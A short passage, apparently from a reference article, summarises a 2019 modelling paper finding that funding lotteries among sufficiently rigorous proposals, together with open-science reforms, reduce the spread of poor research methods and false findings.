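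*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) extends the model to reforms of this kind and to research funding. Setting a minimum standard of rigour and choosing at random among the proposals that met it was the most effective approach. A long list of publications then does not help a laboratory win funding. Publishing more negative results and improving peer review strengthened the effect. Without funding that favoured rigour, these changes still reduced the number of published false findings, but did less to improve the methods that laboratories passed on.
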